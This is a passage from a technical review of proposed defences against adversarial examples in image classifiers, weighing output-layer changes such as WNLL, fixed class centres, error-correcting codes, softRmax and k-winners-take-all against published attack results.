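WNLL labels an image according to its neighbours, so an image that it labels correctly will usually have neighbours mostly from the correct class. The examples therefore show that the layer was accurate, but not why. The same paper shows other attacked images that both kinds of network misclassified.

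Another experiment, on an adversarially trained ResNet56, raised the number of neighbours in the graph from 15 to 60. Natural accuracy fell from 79.89% to 77.92%, and robust accuracy under 20 steps of IFGSM fell from 57.85% to 55.80%. Both fell by about two points, so the number of neighbours seems to affect the layer's accuracy in general, with no separate effect on its resistance to attack.

### Separation and stretching

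Even a large, well-measured separation would not be enough. Let $h$ be the part of the network that computes the features, $L$ its Lipschitz constant, and $m$ the distance from an image's features to the decision boundary. To change the label, an attacker has to move the features by at least $m$. A pixel change of size $\|x'-x\|$ moves them by at most $L\,\|x'-x\|$, so a successful attack requires

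$$\|x'-x\| \;\ge\; \frac{m}{L}.$$

Any adversarial example must be at least $m/L$ away from the image. If a network has $m = 10$ and $L = 10$, the image is safe from any change with an $L_2$ size below 1, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. If another network has the same $m$ but $L = 1{,}000$, the guarantee covers only changes below 0.01, one-fiftieth of the limit. The classes could look equally well separated in a plot of either network's features.

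As with the logits, multiplying all the features by a constant scales $m$ and $L$ by the same factor, so it adds no protection. The plots give some idea of $m$, at least in two dimensions, but none of $L$.

A small $m/L$ does not prove that an attack exists, because the greatest stretching may not lead towards the boundary.

### Copying another image's features

There is a more direct argument against any defence that changes only the output function. Suppose that an attacker can alter a frog picture $x$ so that its features equal those of a truck picture $t$. For any output function $g$,

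$$h(x') = h(t) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(h(x')) = g(h(t)).$$

If $g$ labels the truck correctly, it must also label the altered frog a truck. This applies to softmax, a support vector machine and WNLL (with the rest of the batch fixed), since none of them receives any information about the picture except its features.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that attackers can come close to this. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes, and paired each source image with an unrelated "guide" image. They then changed each colour value of the source by at most 10/255 to bring its features as close as possible to the guide's. The attack did not use class labels.

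On CaffeNet, an early image classifier, none of 100 altered images kept its original label, and 95 received the guide's. On the other networks, 97% to 100% received the guide's label. In the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, the attack reduced the image's distance from the guide to 12% of its original value on average. The altered image was often closer to the guide than the guide's nearest genuine neighbour of the same class. An output function could separate the altered image from the guide only if its boundary fell inside that small gap.

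The attack also changed the images' nearest neighbours. Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered image with those of its guide, excluding the guide itself. All three were the same for 71% to 91% of the images, depending on the network. The claim that an attacked image keeps its correct neighbours is therefore wrong for attacks that target the features. The altered images also looked typical of their new surroundings in two statistical tests, so an output layer that follows the surface of natural features would place them on that surface, among images of the wrong class.

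Tramèr and colleagues later found the same method effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

Matching was less reliable on the small pictures in the handwritten-digit and CIFAR-10 datasets, on which researchers tested WNLL. It worked for some images, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. However, an attacker can change a label without a close match, by moving the features across the boundary. The ten-step attack on the ordinary WNLL network did this for nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

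### When the features are harder to copy

Defenders of WNLL can reply that adversarial training makes features harder to copy. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that changing an image to strengthen a chosen feature of a robustly trained network gradually makes that feature appear in the picture in a form people can recognise. An attacker would then have to draw something like a truck to give an image of a frog the features of a truck, which takes more than a tiny change.

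If the attacker can move the features only part of the way from one class to the other, the position of the boundary matters. Suppose a frog's features are at 0 and a truck's at 10 on a line, and an allowed attack can move either by at most 4. A boundary at 3 leaves the frog vulnerable, while one at 5 protects both. If the attack can move them by 6, no boundary protects both. If it can move them by 500, as it might with $L = 1{,}000$ and a limit of 0.5, the output function is practically irrelevant.

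An output function can therefore help only with images that an attacker can push across the old boundary but not across a better one. Adversarially trained networks probably have some images like this, and WNLL's more convincing gains were also on these networks. But moving the boundary away from the frog images usually brings it closer to the truck images. A large net gain would require many of the softmax boundaries to be badly placed, even though adversarial training had adjusted both the boundaries and the features to resist attack.

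### Tilted boundaries

Three broader accounts of adversarial examples concern the pixel space, and each has consequences for the output function. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the linear explanation. They agree that the attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, but argue that the correct class's lead should grow too if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked much the same.

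They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to use only the right half, so changing its decision required visibly turning black into white.

In their account, real images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes and still tilt so far towards the sheet that it lies close to every image. Suppose that the class means are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the images hardly vary in the second coordinate. An upright boundary through the origin is at a distance of 1 from each mean. Tilting it by 81 degrees reduces that distance to 0.16 but changes almost no labels. For normally distributed data whose variance is a million times smaller in the second coordinate than in the first, tilting the boundary from 9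 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

Tanay and Griffin measured a linear classifier's tilt as the angle between it and a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean. They trained linear classifiers on images of 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. With the strongest regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees. With little regularisation, it was about 83 degrees, and the classifier overfitted by using directions in which the images vary little.

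One of their results is directly relevant to WNLL. When they first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, the same type of penalty no longer prevented tilting. The classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of about $10^{-18}$ could fool it. The penalty had kept the classifier smooth in the rescaled space, where distances no longer reflected distances in pixel space.

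WNLL also imposes smoothness in a transformed space, since it minimises a Dirichlet energy defined by distances between features. If the feature map greatly stretches some small pixel changes, a function can be smooth over the features but very steep over the pixels. Boundary tilting therefore gives a reason to expect protection from a smoother output function only if the features preserve pixel distances reasonably well.

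The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and its extension to deep networks is a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance. The gradient of the loss would then lie mostly along the manifold of real images, which would explain why attacks on robust networks produce more natural-looking changes.

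Recent measurements show that a few tilted planes can't be the whole explanation. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched from each for the direction with the closest boundary, then for the closest one at right angles to those already found, up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions. The boundaries must therefore bend, because a purely linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine such directions. Any direction at right angles to those nine leaves the differences between the logits unchanged.

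Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. They compared two residual architectures and did not test interpolating outputs, but the result gives some reason to expect that changing the training would help more than changing the last layer.

### Dimples around the training images

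In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and Melamed (2021) also start from a thin sheet of real images, but they describe how the boundary gets close to it during training. The boundary first moves quickly from a random position until it nearly coincides with the sheet, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

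An attacker can leave the sheet and cross a dimple with a tiny change. Because that change points away from all real images, it looks like noise and does not resemble the target class. Shamir and Melamed report that experiments on synthetic and natural images strongly support the model. They also distinguish these changes from perturbations along the sheet, which have very different properties.

On this account, an output function helps only if it makes the dimples deeper. Training on unaltered images does little to deepen them, because the images all lie on the sheet and shallow dimples are enough to classify them. WNLL's template consists of more images from the same sheet, so unlike adversarial training, it provides no examples of how to classify images off the sheet.

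Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinary networks lay close to the images and that adversarial training moved them away. Both findings are compatible with this picture, but they also follow from other accounts. A sharper test would be to track the boundary during training, with softmax and with an interpolating output, and check whether it approaches the sheet before the dimples form.

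### Useful patterns that are easy to change

In the third account, networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but are easy to change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) attributes this account to a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of 0.01 in trucks and −0.01 in frogs. A network can use it to classify unaltered images correctly, but an attacker allowed to shift it by 0.03 can reverse its sign.

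This differs from the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin suspected in deep networks. Removing the fragile patterns should lower natural accuracy if they are useful, but not if they come only from overfitting. Adversarial training does lower natural accuracy, which fits the view that the patterns are useful better, although training on attacked images could reduce accuracy for other reasons. Tanay and Griffin also allowed for an intermediate case, in which some tilt makes a linear classifier more accurate.

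If networks rely on non-robust features, the output function acts too late to help. The attacked image of a frog contains the texture of a truck, and the network detects that texture and places the image among trucks in feature space. Preventing this requires changing which patterns the network learns. WNLL can do little to change them, because its loss updates only the buffer block. GLL's loss updates the whole network, so training with it could in principle produce different patterns.

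An experiment with untrained networks suggests that learned patterns are not the only cause. Sabour and colleagues repeated their feature matching on CaffeNet with random weights, setting each layer's weight vectors at right angles to each other. At a limit of 10/255, the distance to the guide again fell to 12% of its original value. Since that network had learned nothing from data, the architecture alone can make features easy to copy.

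Salvatore and colleagues propose a different geometric cause. They estimate the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% probability. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole input space is likely to pass close to any given image. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was lower where the dimension was higher.

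Part of this correlation may come from how members of the set are found. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and change it until the network is confident. The noise fills nearly all 3,072 dimensions, and a fragile network needs only a small change to become confident, so its samples stay close to noise. A high dimension could therefore be a result of fragility as well as a cause.

Their theoretical model also explains the trend better than it explains the actual size of adversarial changes. It replaces the set with a randomly placed ellipsoid and calculates its distance from a random image. The squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills every dimension. But a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is four times the $L_2$ size of the largest change allowed at 8/255.

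If their account is right, a good output function should give low confidence to inputs that look nothing like the training images. WNLL has no such mechanism. Its ten values always add up to 1, and because $\sigma$ adapts to the distance of the neighbours, the weights don't shrink when all the neighbours are far away. If a noise image's nearest template images are all trucks, WNLL can confidently label it a truck.

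### A measurement that would settle the question

One could freeze an adversarially trained network and compare a linear softmax layer with WNLL on the same features. For each test image, the experimenter would run several attacks, including feature matching, and record the smallest pixel change that alters each classifier's label. Because both classifiers use the same feature map, any difference comes from the position of the boundary. If WNLL consistently requires larger changes, its curved boundary helps. If its advantage appears only when the attacker follows the gradient of the linear branch, the geometric explanation fails for this network.

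Training a second network with WNLL from the start would show whether the layer also leads to better features. The experimenter would compare the distance $m$ to the boundary, measured in all 64 dimensions, with how far an attack within $\epsilon$ can move the features towards that boundary. The published plots suggest that WNLL increases $m$. That would make the network more robust only if the distance an attack can move the features does not increase by as large a factor.

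## Does placing classes far apart in feature space make a network robust?

Wide spacing by itself has not made networks robust, because an attacker can still move an image's features from one class to another. Several defences give each class a fixed target in feature space, train the network to map each image to its class's target, and label a new image by its nearest target. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cut the robust accuracy of one such defence from 24% to under 0.5%, and of a related one from 57% to under 5%. Fixed targets may still help adversarial training a little, but the evidence is weak.

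### Ten points as far apart as possible

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, worked out where to place the targets. They modelled the features of each class as a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary between two of them lies halfway between their centres. Unless the clouds overlap a lot, the average distance from a feature vector to that boundary is almost exactly half the distance between the centres. The task is then to find $L$ centres, each within distance $r$ of the origin, whose closest pair is as far apart as possible.

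A short calculation gives the limit. For any such vectors $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_L$,

$$\sum_{i<j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 \;=\; L\sum_i\|\mu_i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_i\mu_i\Big\|^2 \;\le\; L^2r^2.$$

There are $L(L-1)/2$ pairs, and the smallest squared distance can't exceed the average, so the closest pair is at most $r\sqrt{2L/(L-1)}$ apart. The Max-Mahalanobis centres reach this limit because they all have length $r$, add up to zero and are equally far from each other. Three of them form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

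For ten classes, the distance is 1.49$r$, about 5% more than the 1.41$r$ between ten vectors at right angles to each other, which need no optimisation. For a hundred classes, the gain is 0.5%. The orthogonal vectors already form the same shape, but it is not centred on the origin. Centring it leaves the distances unchanged but shortens the vectors to 0.95$r$ for ten classes, and stretching them back to length $r$ produces the 5% gain.

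Longer vectors don't help either. Pang and colleagues set $r$ to 10, which puts the centres 14.9 apart and each boundary 7.45 from the nearest centres. With $r = 100$, all these distances would be ten times as large. But the network can reach the longer targets simply by multiplying its features by ten. As the previous section explained, that adds no protection, because the effect of every pixel change grows by the same factor. (They chose $r$ by its validation error. Very long centres tended to make the network's weights grow sharply.)

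Their theorem therefore describes robustness to changes in feature space. They expected this to make the network robust to pixel changes too, but that depends on how much the network amplifies small changes in the input, and the method does not limit this.

### A softmax layer with frozen weights

The 2018 network applies softmax to $-\frac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_k\|^2$, where $z$ is the feature vector. Expanding the square gives

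$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = z\cdot\mu_k-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2-\tfrac{1}{2}r^2.$$

The last two terms are the same for every class, so softmax cancels them. This leaves an ordinary linear layer whose weights the designers fixed in advance. The boundaries are as flat as before, and any added robustness has to come from the features the network learns.

The first tests used an attack that wasn't working. Under an iterative version of FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 0.04, the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2%, compared with 5.5% for softmax. Accuracy was still 89.7% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.20, about six times the usual limit, but a working attack would have lowered it much more when $\epsilon$ was five times as large. A year later the same group tested the method with 50 steps of PGD at an $\epsilon$ of 8/255. Accuracy was 9.7% when any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, and at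 most 1% when the attack aimed at a particular label.

That test comes from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, who proposed a replacement. They objected that softmax cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering its loss by pushing features outwards and spreading them thinly. Their loss pulls each feature vector onto the centre of its class $y$ instead:

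$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_y\|^2$$

They argued that this packs the training images densely around the centres, and that robust learning needs many examples close together. But density in feature space, like distance, changes when the features are rescaled. Dividing all features by ten makes them far denser without removing any adversarial examples.

The network trained with the new loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 3.6% for softmax. With the same loss but centres placed at random on the sphere, accuracy was 18.4%. So even on the original figures, most of the gain came from the loss, and only about six points came from the optimal spacing.

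### Aiming at the centres

The network trained with the centre loss is the one mentioned earlier, with one logit near 0 and the others near −200. If the logits are negative squared distances, the spacing of the centres explains these values. The squared distance between two centres is $14.9^2 \approx 222$, so an image at its own centre would have logits of 0 and about −222. Rescaling the logits weakened this defence only slightly.

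Pang and colleagues had also tried attacking the centre loss by pushing the features away from the correct centre. This can move the features in a direction that doesn't change the label. Suppose the frog centre is at (10, 0), the truck centre is at (−10, 0) and a frog picture's features are at (11, 0). The loss rises fastest to the right, away from the truck centre, and the label remains frog however far the attack moves the features in that direction.

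The better attack picks a wrong class $i$ and minimises $\|z-\mu_i\|^2$ to move the features towards that class's centre. Tramèr and colleagues did this for every wrong class in turn, which brought accuracy below 0.5% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.031 (about 8/255). This is feature matching, made easier because the defence supplies the target features. Pang and colleagues had reported a targeted attack with the same loss that left accuracy at 26.6%. The difference is probably due to the number of targets, since an attack on an image may fail with one target class and succeed with another.

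The changes didn't have to be stretched much for this to work. Moving all 3,072 pixel values by 0.031 gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.72. If a picture's features start on their centre, stretching that distance by a factor of 4.3 reaches a boundary 7.45 away.

The original tests suggested that the defence might not be robust. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average $L_2$ change of 0.17, which is more than the 0.07 for softmax but well below the usual limit of 0.5. Accuracy under a gradient-free attack fell from 57% to 37% when the attack used 8,192 samples instead of 128 to estimate each gradient.

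### Redundant bits

Error-correcting codes protect messages on a noisy line by adding redundant bits, so that the receiver can recover the message even if a few bits arrive wrong. In 2019, Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to class labels. Each class gets a codeword $C_k$, a list of +1s and −1s. The network produces one number per bit, the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and the probability of class $k$ is

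$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_i \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\,0)}.$$

In the usual one-hot code, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, any two codewords differ in two places. Verma and Swami took their codewords from Hadamard matrices, in which any two rows differ in half their places. With 16 bits, two codewords differ in eight places, so the right codeword is still the closest even if three bits are completely wrong. With 32 bits, the code tolerates seven such errors.

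This protects very well against random errors. If each of the 32 bits flipped independently with a probability of 10%, the output would be at least as close to a given wrong codeword as to the right one only about six times in 100,000. But an attacker doesn't flip bits at random, and the redundancy helps little if one change to the picture pushes the 16 bits that differ between the codewords for frog and truck in the wrong direction together.

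The code doesn't move the classes further apart relative to the length of the codewords either. The rows of a Hadamard matrix are at right angles, so the distance between any two codewords is 1.41 times their length, the same as for one-hot targets. Verma and Swami argued that an attacker has to move the outputs further in absolute terms. This helps if the outputs are no more sensitive to the pixels than those of a softmax network, and they report that this was the case on several datasets.

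To make errors less correlated, they divided the bits among separate networks with no shared weights. On CIFAR-10, this mattered far more than the code:

| Network | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| One-hot code, two networks | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, four networks | 89.1% | 57.4% |
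| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The six-point difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit codes may have little to do with error correction. In the standard construction of Hadamard matrices, each of the first ten rows of the 32-bit matrix is the corresponding 16-bit row written twice. If Verma and Swami used this construction, the longer code gave the networks no new distinctions to learn.

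Most of the measured robustness came from a numerically very unstable chain of operations in the code. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied a sigmoid to each output, took a logarithm, and passed the result to softmax, after which the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. When they removed the sigmoid and the inner logarithm and switched to the margin loss, accuracy at an $\epsilon$ of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, started five times from different random points, and counted a success at any step of the attack.

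Other researchers had already built on the inflated figure. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trains all the bits jointly and reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method. That method's true accuracy under attack is below 5%, so outperforming it is poor evidence of robustness unless the attack is adapted to both defences. Some researchers still support output codes, and *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning them as a defence.

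### softRmax

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, kept one output per class but replaced the exponential in softmax. Softmax gives the same probabilities as a model with a Gaussian cloud around each one-hot vector $e_k$. Their function, softRmax, uses the inverse squared distance to $e_k$ instead:

$$p_k = \frac{1/\|z-e_k\|^2}{\sum_i 1/\|z-e_i\|^2}$$

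SoftRmax is therefore also a layer with fixed, orthogonal targets. Since $\|z-e_k\|^2 = \|z\|^2-2z_k+1$, the closest target is always the one for the largest logit, so softRmax and softmax give the same label for the same logits. Their probabilities differ, which changes training and the gradients available to an attacker.

Wang and Loog expected that, because the targets have length 1, a network couldn't lower its loss by making its logits ever larger and would have to move the decision boundary away from the training images instead. This is plausible, and their plots for simple two-dimensional data show it happening.

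The other benefit, called conservativeness, is that probabilities return to chance level far from the data. With two classes, logits of (1, 0) give the first class a probability of 1, but logits of (10, 0) give it only 0.55. An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss may therefore push the logits outwards. At (1.2, 0), for example, the gradient points almost along the first axis, so a step mainly raises the logit of the correct class. This increases the loss but leaves the predicted label correct, so the attack fails.

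Wang and Loog say this isn't gradient obfuscation because the loss surface is smooth. But the attacker has the same problem, since the gradient doesn't help find an adversarial example even though one may exist nearby. Following the gradient of the difference between two logits would avoid this problem.

On CIFAR-10, at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, ten steps of BIM (another name for IFGSM) left 44.25% accuracy with softRmax and 10.39% with softmax. Natural accuracy was practically the same for both. One of their experiments suggests that the attack was missing adversarial examples. They moved handwritten digits towards the average image of another class, without using the network. For eight of the ten digits, this crude attack lowered softRmax's accuracy further than a gradient attack with full access to the network did. They took this as proof that conservativeness protects the network, but it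 is also a standard warning sign of masked gradients.

Ingendaa (2024), in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis that Loog supervised, repeated the experiments and added new ones. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, 10 steps, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 6.32% | 50.97% |
| BIM, 50 steps, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 0.57% | 26.28% |
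| Targeted FGSM, white-box, $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | 12.30% | 50.57% |
| Targeted FGSM, transferred from another network, $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | 44.09% | 41.18% |

These values of $\epsilon$ apply to standardised pixels, so 0.1 is about 6/255 on the usual scale. Taking more, smaller steps within the same limit halved softRmax's accuracy. Ingendaa regards the remaining 26% as strong evidence against gradient obfuscation, but such a large drop suggests ten steps were far too few, and fifty may also be too few. The transfer attack reduced softRmax's accuracy more than the white-box attack did, leaving it slightly below softmax's accuracy under the same transfer attack. On handwritten digits, ten-step BIM at 0.1 left softmax with 92.25% accuracy and softRmax with 59.32%.

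The best evidence for softRmax comes from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary using the raw logits. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed changes about five times as large to fool softRmax as to fool softmax. This could reflect a wider margin, or a boundary that DeepFool's straight-line approximation follows badly. A decision-based attack would have helped distinguish these explanations, but it was too slow to finish on CIFAR-10, and on simpler images it showed no consistent advantage for softRmax. Ingendaa concludes that softRmax suits settings where white-box robustness matters. That seems too generous, because a white-box attacker can also use the transfer attack.

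### Other ways to measure distance

A designer can also change what "far apart" means. In tropical geometry, the distance between two vectors is the largest coordinate of their difference minus the smallest. The distance between (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), for example, is 3. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) puts a layer that uses this distance at the end of a convolutional network and reports robustness in experiments on images. It also argues that the Carlini-Wagner attack may not reach the best adversarial example, because the decision boundary has a discrete geometry. If so, that is a limitation of the attack, and the adversarial example still exists. Except where coordinates tie for largest or smallest, the gradient of a tropical distance involves only two coordinates, so an attacker could try replacing the maximum and minimum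 with smooth approximations.

Hyperbolic classifiers place the features in a curved space that has much more room far from the centre than ordinary space. *Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers* (2021) found that with adversarial training they are about as robust as ordinary networks. They did better on handwritten digits when trained with an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and tested at 0.2 and 0.3, but the attack was one-step FGSM.

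Small gains under standard attacks can disappear under stronger ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Two training set-ups in that comparison seemed to improve robustness under FGSM and PGD but made no difference under AutoAttack, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

### Fixed targets with adversarial training

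Adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move the features, so good spacing is more likely to matter in a network trained this way. Pang and colleagues combined adversarial training with their centre loss in 2019. The table shows accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD and the average $L_2$ change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed.

| Attack used in training | Loss | Natural accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 | $L_2$ change |
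|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | Softmax | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% | 0.63 |
| Targeted PGD | Centres | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% | 0.85 |
| Untargeted PGD | Softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 0.68 |
| Untargeted PGD | Centres | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% | 0.73 |

Untargeted training gives the stronger softmax baseline, and the centres improve on it by only 1.1 points at 8/255. Their 45.1% accuracy at 16/255 looks suspicious, because doubling $\epsilon$ lowered that network's accuracy by eight points and its softmax counterpart's by 32. These attacks also used the same losses that had overestimated the accuracy of the network without adversarial training by more than 24 points. I would not place much trust in a one-point gain until someone has attacked this network by targeting all nine centres too.

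Hypersphere embedding is a less rigid way to combine the two. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scale every feature vector and every class's weight vector to a fixed length, so that the logits depend only on the angles between them. Neither the network nor the attacker then gains anything by lengthening the features. They added this to five kinds of adversarial training and reported consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with little extra computation. It seems the more promising approach because it fixes only the lengths and lets training choose the directions. But it doesn't limit how far a small change to the pixels can turn a feature vector. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) points out that existing adversarial training did not use the angles, and adds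 two penalties that do.

### Ordinary networks find the same arrangement

Towards the end of long training, the features of each class tend to move closer to their mean, and the class means tend to become equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho documented this in 2020 as neural collapse. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) adds that the classifier's weights line up with the class means, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) defines the ideal arrangement, in which the cosine of the angle between any two of the $K$ means is $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. The vectors in this arrangement are the same as the Max-Mahalanobis centres.

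Softmax training therefore tends to produce on its own the spacing that Pang and colleagues imposed, yet ordinary softmax networks have almost no robustness. According to *CÆNL* (2026), earlier work by Su and colleagues showed that small adversarial changes disrupt this arrangement in non-robust networks. Unaltered images fall into neat clusters, but an attacked image may fall outside all of them.

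The arrangement isn't necessary for robustness either. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found strong collapse after standard adversarial training, for both unaltered and attacked images, but none after TRADES, which also produces robust networks. It also found that nearest-neighbour classifiers built on a network's features could be very robust, though in ordinary networks this robustness dropped quickly from the early layers to the later ones. If the attacks targeted the whole network and not these classifiers, the results overstate their robustness. Even so, they suggest that the weakness may lie in how the layers transform an image, well before the output function compares it with any target.

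Recent papers disagree about how to arrange the classes. *3D-ANC* (2025) spaces class centres at equal angles to make 3D shape recognition more robust. *CCAR* (2026) argues against this arrangement because it spreads every class over all the feature dimensions. It instead gives each class its own block of features, with nearly empty regions between the blocks to absorb an attack. Here again, the protection depends on how far a small change to the pixels moves the features.

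## Do discontinuous or sparse activation functions stop attacks?

Changing the activation function at least targets the right part of a network if its weakness lies in how its layers transform an image. k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) replaces ReLU with a discontinuous function, so a tiny change to the image can abruptly change activations throughout the network. Combined with adversarial training, k-WTA appeared to achieve 50.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a stronger attack reduced this to 0.16%.

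In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) wanted to make adversarial examples too hard to find, so their defence is gradient masking by design. They did not try to remove the examples, which they doubted anyone could do without losing natural accuracy.

### Keeping the largest values

For a layer with outputs $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the function is

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest outputs,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

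ReLU acts on each value separately, whereas k-WTA compares all the values in a layer and keeps only the $k$ largest. Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues fix a sparsity ratio $\gamma$ and set $k$ to $\gamma N$, rounded down, where $N$ is the number of outputs in the layer. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 outputs, and a ratio of 0.1 keeps 6,553 of them. Finding the largest values takes little extra time. Networks with a ratio below 0.2 learn slowly, so they first train with a higher ratio and then lower it in small steps, training for two epochs after each.

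Suppose a layer has four outputs, 3.00, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, and $k$ is 2. The function keeps the two largest and sets the others to zero. A unit in the next layer gives the four outputs weights of 1, 9, 4 and 1, so it receives 3.00 × 1 + 2.00 × 9 = 21. If a slight change to the picture raises the third output from 1.99 to 2.01, the function keeps the third output instead of the second, and the next unit receives 3.00 × 1 + 2.01 × 4 = 11.04. With ReLU, the same change would have moved the sum from 29.46 to 29.54.

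In general, when output $j$ overtakes output $i$ at a common value $y^*$, the input to the next layer jumps by

$$(W_j - W_i)\,y^*,$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights that the next layer gives to the two outputs. Here that is (4 − 9) × 2.00 = −10. A smaller $k$ raises the value an output needs to win, which makes the jumps larger.

The gradient contains no information about such a jump. Before the swap, the third output is switched off, so the slope with respect to it is zero. An attacker who wants to lower the sum can't tell from the gradient that raising this output by 0.02 would cut the sum almost in half. Between jumps, the network is linear and has an ordinary gradient, but that gradient is valid only over a minute distance. Xiao and colleagues describe the gradient as undefined, which is true only at the jumps.

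### Why the jumps are dense, and why training still works

Their first theorem concerns a layer with $m$ inputs, $l$ units, random Gaussian weights and no bias. Multiplying the whole picture by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, so the theorem counts only $d(x,x')$, the part of a change that is at right angles to the picture. It requires that

$$l \;\ge\; C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

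for some constant $C$. Then, with a probability of at least $1-2^{-m}$, every picture $x'$ with $d(x,x')^2/\|x\|^2 \ge \beta$ has a different set of winners from $x$. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is sure to cause a jump.

The proof relies on many outputs lying close to the cut-off. With 10,000 units and a ratio of 0.1, the outputs around the thousandth place typically differ from their neighbours by about 0.0006 standard deviations. A random change with 0.1% of the picture's length moves each output independently by about 0.001 standard deviations, which is often enough to swap a winner and a loser.

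The theorem requires far more width than this because it covers every direction at once. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture and a change of 8/255 per value, the condition would require more than 100 million units if $C$ were 1, while the first layer of a typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 65,536 outputs. The theorem also applies to random weights, so it explains why jumps should be common but doesn't guarantee them in a trained network.

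The jumps could also disrupt training, because training changes the ranking of the outputs. A second theorem addresses this by showing that, for any finite set of inputs that point in different directions, a wide enough layer gives each one a set of winners that doesn't overlap with any other, with high probability. Training could then adjust the weights for one image without affecting the rest. But if every image activates a tenth of the units, at most ten images can have separate winners, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem can apply to a whole training set only at a much smaller ratio than the ones in the experiments. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets overlap in practice.

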